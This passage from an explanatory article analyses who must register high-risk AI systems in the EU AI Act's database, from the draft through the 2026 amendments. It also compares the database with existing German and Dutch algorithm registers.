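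Their last concern about these rules was for customers of general-purpose AI services such as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 text generator, which customers could connect to their own software. Such services are meant to be repurposed and configured. A small recruitment agency that set one up to score CVs could become the provider of a high-risk system, and would then have to assess whether it met the draft Act's requirements and register it. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that such users might lack the capacity or expertise to do this. The agency would also lack the necessary information, because only the model's developer knows how it selected and cleaned the training data. The final Act eases this problem by requiring most developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build AI systems on them, though the agency still has to do the assessment.

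### What the authors proposed about deployers

All these cases concern organisations that build, repurpose or alter a system. An employer that buys a CV-screening tool and uses it as the vendor intended is only a deployer, and the draft did not require it to register anything. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius did not expressly propose a registration duty for such deployers in either the preprint or the published article, though others campaigned for one.

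Their reasoning lends some support to the idea. If it matters to applicants that an employer ranks them with software it built, it presumably matters as much when the employer bought the software. But Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius did not draw that conclusion. They came closest in a passage on chatbots, where they suggested that the draft could drop its distinction between user and provider and "think in hybrids". That passage is about who must disclose that a text comes from a machine, and they did not apply it to the database.

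Two years earlier, Veale had been the lead author for a commission set up by the Law Society of England and Wales, the solicitors' professional body. Its report, *Algorithms in the Criminal Justice System* (Veale, 2019), recommended a national register of algorithmic systems in criminal justice, including those that use no personal data, with details of the datasets and of any audits for discrimination. The commission had found it extremely hard to establish which algorithms police forces, prisons and courts were using, and had to rely on freedom of information law, organisations willing to give evidence and chance disclosures. It also recommended secure access to the systems for researchers and journalists, and a right for civil society organisations to complain on behalf of groups. The commission accepted that people might game systems they understood, but thought this risk "often overstated"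 compared with the risks of secrecy.

A reader commenting on Artificial Lawyer's *Create A National Register of Algorithms* (2019), a news report on the recommendation, objected that calculating the average age of convicted criminals is also an algorithm, and asked when a small change makes a new one. The commission had left the criteria and thresholds for inclusion to a public consultation. The draft Act dealt with the first point through the list in Annex III and the second through the rule on substantial modification.

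The 2019 recommendation is the closest known precedent in either author's work, but it falls well short of a proposal that deployers register under the AI Act. It came from the commission as a whole, covered one sector in England and Wales, and did not specify whether the police force or its supplier would file the entry. No similar proposal by Zuiderveen Borgesius is known.

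## Who must register, from the draft to the amended Act

The draft Act required only providers to register, so its database would not have shown who used a system. A woman whose benefit application had been rejected could have looked up a welfare-scoring tool there, but not whether her own city used it.

### The campaign to register uses

In April 2023, while Parliament was settling its position on the draft, the Berlin-based non-profit AlgorithmWatch published *Ensure consistent and meaningful public transparency*, a position paper calling on the EU to close this gap. It wrote the paper with the support of four other civil society groups. AlgorithmWatch reasoned that an AI system's effects depend heavily on how and where an organisation uses it. One city might respond to a high risk score with a phone call and another with a fraud investigation, but the vendor's entry would be the same for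 both. Because the Act relied so much on companies assessing themselves, AlgorithmWatch wanted outsiders to be able to check what happened in practice.

The paper proposed that every organisation using a high-risk system, public or private, should register each use before starting it. Public authorities would also register all their other AI systems. Each entry would name the organisation and describe the system's purpose, the place and period of use, its general logic and the people it was likely to affect. Entries for high-risk systems would also include the results of an impact assessment. The organisation could withhold these results from the public on privacy grounds if it gave them to the national authority. The proposal had no exception for the police.

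The main difficulty with requiring users of a system to register is the number of entries, since a vendor may sell one CV-screening tool to thousands of employers. Each employer would have to explain software it did not write, but most of the work would come from the length of the proposed form. A shorter form, asking only for the employer's name, its purpose in using the tool and a link to the vendor's entry, would take a few minutes.

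Companies could also object that registration would reveal trade secrets. A bank, for example, may not want its rivals to know whose credit-scoring software it uses. That commercial interest is real but not very strong. The final Act requires deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, so the bank's customers will learn that it uses such a system, though not necessarily which one.

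The police have a better case for secrecy about some tools, such as software for analysing covert recordings, than about tools that estimate the risk of reoffending. A suspect gains little from knowing that the police estimate this risk, since he can't change his criminal record.

Parliament and the Council each wanted to make some deployers of high-risk systems register, but neither wanted to require it of every private deployer. The Council's position of December 2022 required public authorities to register, but exempted police, border and asylum authorities. Parliament's position of June 2023 did not exempt the police. It also extended the duty to "gatekeepers", the very large platform companies that the EU regulates under its Digital Markets Act, and allowed other deployers to register voluntarily. The compromise they reached in December 2023 left out the gatekeepers and included the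 police, but the public cannot read the police entries.

### The rules in the final Act

European Commission's *Article 49*, an official copy of the text as amended in July 2026, puts the duty to register on three groups:

- providers of high-risk systems listed in Annex III;
- providers that have concluded that their listed system is exempt under Article 6(3);
- deployers that are public authorities or EU bodies, or that act on behalf of one.

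Providers must register before they put a high-risk system on the market or into service. Before using such a system, public-sector deployers must register themselves, select the system in the database and record their use of it. A private company that runs welfare scoring on a city's behalf must register too. Under Article 26, a public authority may not use a high-risk system that it finds is missing from the database, so a vendor that wants public customers has a commercial reason to register.

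artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 131* says other deployers may register voluntarily, but the operative articles contain no such option. The European Commission's *Article 71*, which governs the database, provides for entries by deployers only if they are public bodies or act for one. The Commission could accept entries from other deployers, such as a bank, but nothing in the two articles requires it to provide a way to submit them.

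Annex VIII lists what each entry must contain. Providers of high-risk systems must supply roughly what the draft required, plus a short description of the data the system uses and of its operating logic. Public-sector deployers give their contact details, a link to the provider's entry, and summaries of the fundamental rights impact assessment that the Act requires and of any data protection impact assessment. In *AICat*, which proposes a format for the database, Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis (2025) point out that providers need not state which AI models their systems contain. If researchers discovered that a widely used language model discriminated against older applicants, they could not use the database to find the recruitment tools built on it.

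Article 71 requires the Commission to make the public part easy to navigate and machine-readable. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a separate, secure section. Only the Commission and the national authorities that supervise these uses can read it, and those authorities must be data protection authorities or bodies with comparable independence. Entries in this section omit the description of data and logic, the instructions for use and the summaries of impact assessments. The authorities can demand documents from a provider, but they have less information for deciding which providers to ask.

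Golpayegani and colleagues' table of registration duties puts all biometric systems in the database's non-public section. Article 49 puts them there only if they are used in law enforcement, migration, asylum or border control management, so the provider of an emotion recognition system for shops would have to register it publicly.

High-risk systems in critical infrastructure, such as safety components in the electricity supply, appear only in national registers. The Act does not specify who must register them, when, or with what information. Oddly, because the national rule covers only high-risk systems, a provider that considers its infrastructure system exempt must register it in the public EU database, while a provider whose system is high-risk need not.

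### A city, a bank and a police force

Suppose a city buys a tool that scores applicants for welfare benefits, a bank buys one that scores loan applicants, and a police force buys one that assesses a person's risk of reoffending. In each case, an outside vendor is the provider.

| Buyer | Draft Act | Final Act: vendor's entry | Final Act: buyer's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | Public entry by the vendor, with instructions for use; none by the city | Public, with instructions for use | Public, with summaries of impact assessments |
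| Bank | Public entry by the vendor, with instructions for use; none by the bank | Public, with instructions for use | None required |
| Police force | Public entry by the vendor, without instructions for use; none by the police | Closed to the public | Closed to the public, without summaries of impact assessments |

The change helps the city's residents most, because they can find out that the city uses the tool, follow the link to the vendor's instructions and read what the city concluded about the risks to their rights.

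Little changes for the bank's customers. The Act requires the bank to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, as credit scoring is one of the few private uses that need one. The bank must report the results to the market surveillance authority, but it does not have to publish even a summary. Two banks could thus score their customers in the same way, but a bank would appear in the database only if it wrote its own software and so counted as a provider.

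The public learns less about the police tool under the final Act than it would have under the draft, which withheld only the instructions. Under the final Act, the public learns nothing about the tool from the database, though the supervisory authority learns which force uses it. The final Act also bans tools that predict, solely from a profile or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime, so the police may use this one only if it also draws on other evidence.

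### The attempt to drop exempted systems

In November 2025 the Commission proposed, as part of the Digital Omnibus, that providers should no longer have to register systems they considered exempt under Article 6(3). Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de tijdelijke commissie Grondrechten en constitutionele toetsing* (2026), a letter from a committee of the Dutch lower house, cites the Commission's estimate that this would save 1,485 companies €100 each, or less than €150,000 across the whole EU.

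*A view from Brussels*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reported that industry largely welcomed the idea, while civil society groups and some legislators feared a loophole. The European Data Protection Board, in which the EU's data protection authorities cooperate, advised against it in January 2026. It expected the change to give companies more reason to declare their systems exempt, and authorities and the public to lose sight of potentially dangerous systems. The Dutch government opposed the change for the same reason. Providers would still have to document their reasoning and show it to an authority on request, but an authority can only request the file on a system it knows about, and the database is the obvious place to find out about one.

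The objectors largely prevailed. The Brussels Times reported in *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* that the provisional agreement between Parliament and the Council restored the duty to register. The law firm Travers Smith described this as a reversal of earlier drafts in its briefing *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines*. The European Union calls registration of these systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" in recital 22 of the adopted text.

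The same recital provides for simpler entries. The Omnibus deletes two points from the list in Annex VIII: the short summary of the grounds on which the provider considers its system exempt, and the list of countries where the system is available. The provider must still state which of the four conditions it relies on, but the vendor of a recruitment tool can register it as "preparatory" without telling the public why that description fits. A Spanish inspector also cannot see from the entry whether anyone sells the tool in Spain.

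The committee of the Tweede Kamer had valued registration partly because citizens could read why a system did not count as high-risk, but the legislator removed that information. The provider must still write down its reasoning, so leaving out a summary saves it very little work. For exempted systems in policing and migration, the entry also omits the condition the provider relies on for the exemption. Article 49 still requires those providers to fill in one of the deleted points, presumably because nobody updated the cross-reference.

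### When the duty to register begins

The Act generally applies from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed only the high-risk rules in Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems. It did not postpone Article 49, which is in Section 5 of that chapter, or Article 71, which is in Chapter VIII, so on the wording of Article 113 both have applied since 2 August 2026. The pre-amendment copy of *Article 71* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same date.

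Henning (2026) noted in the Euractiv report *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* that companies might therefore still have to register by August 2026. The literal reading has some support, since Parliament and the Council could see the timetable and chose which sections to postpone.

But it fits badly with the rest of the Act. Article 49 covers high-risk and exempted systems, but Article 6, which determines which systems those are, does not yet apply to Annex III. A provider would have to upload a declaration that its system met requirements not yet in force. Articles 16 and 26, which repeat the duty to register for providers and public-sector deployers, are also postponed, and the Act's own fines are for breaches of those articles rather than of Article 49.

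The transitional rule in Article 111 supports the same reading. If a high-risk system is on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply, the Act covers it only once its design changes significantly. Probably nobody has to register a standalone system before 2 December 2027, but the legislator could have removed the doubt by adding Section 5 to the list.

This transitional rule will also leave gaps in the database after it opens. If the bank's credit-scoring tool is on sale before December 2027 and its design stays the same, the vendor may never have to register it. The exemption also covers copies of the same model sold later. The Tweede Kamer committee warned that postponing the rules gave companies a reason to launch products before the deadline. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030, so residents might not find the city's welfare tool in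 the database until then.

There was no working database to register in. Henning reported in July 2026 that the Commission would establish it only in the second half of 2027. By late August the Commission had a trial site online, labelled "POC", the usual abbreviation for proof of concept. Its front page, the European Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database*, listed no systems. The page advertised "a comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU", but the database cannot provide one because private deployers need not register, police entries are secret and most infrastructure systems are listed elsewhere. The Commission had not announced an opening by early December 2026.

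### What existing registers contain

The EU database has no entries to examine, so the best evidence comes from registers that governments already run. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, audited two German platforms. The federal government launched one of them, the Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten (marketplace of AI opportunities), in January 2025 for AI in public administration. The other, Plattform Lernende Systeme (learning systems platform), mainly presents research and industrial projects and listed 1,305 of them.

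The researchers took a detailed 2025 proposal for a national German register, which AlgorithmWatch published, and turned its goals into checklists. They then checked each item against what an outsider could see on the two sites and marked it as fulfilled, partly fulfilled, not fulfilled or impossible to assess.

Both platforms gave reasonably good information on basic facts such as a system's name and purpose, but poor information on risk. The government marketplace has fields for data protection impact assessments, but they were empty for every system the researchers analysed, with no explanation. Its fields on risks, affected people and human oversight were filled in inconsistently. The industrial platform published no risk classification. The marketplace had grown from 46 active systems at launch to 115 in May 2026, but Peljto and colleagues could not establish what share of the government's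 AI this represented. They found no entries from the Federal Criminal Police Office or the federal police, despite credible reports that German police use AI. The example they cite concerns the police of one state, North Rhine-Westphalia, so it does not show that either federal force had failed to list a system.

The audit can only partly predict how the EU database will turn out. Its checklist gives a missing logo the same weight as missing results of a rights assessment, and the German platforms were built more for exchanging ideas between offices and firms than for public scrutiny. Participation is also voluntary. But the marketplace's fields largely match those in Annex VIII, so the blanks are still informative. Public bodies left out the information a citizen would have needed to judge the risk, even though the form had fields for it. Under the final Act a city will have a legal duty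 to fill in the corresponding fields, but the quality of its summaries will depend on whether an authority reads them.

Peljto and colleagues review similar experience in the Netherlands, which has had a national algorithm register since December 2022. A 2024 study by Nieuwenhuizen found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing, and that only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. Supervisors and civil society groups told her the information was of limited use. An earlier study found that the Amsterdam and Helsinki city registers listed mostly uncontroversial systems, and none for detecting welfare fraud or predicting crime.

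Nieuwenhuizen also found that filling in an entry made civil servants consider whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing the risks. The EU database could have the same effect on the city's officials even if few residents ever consult it.
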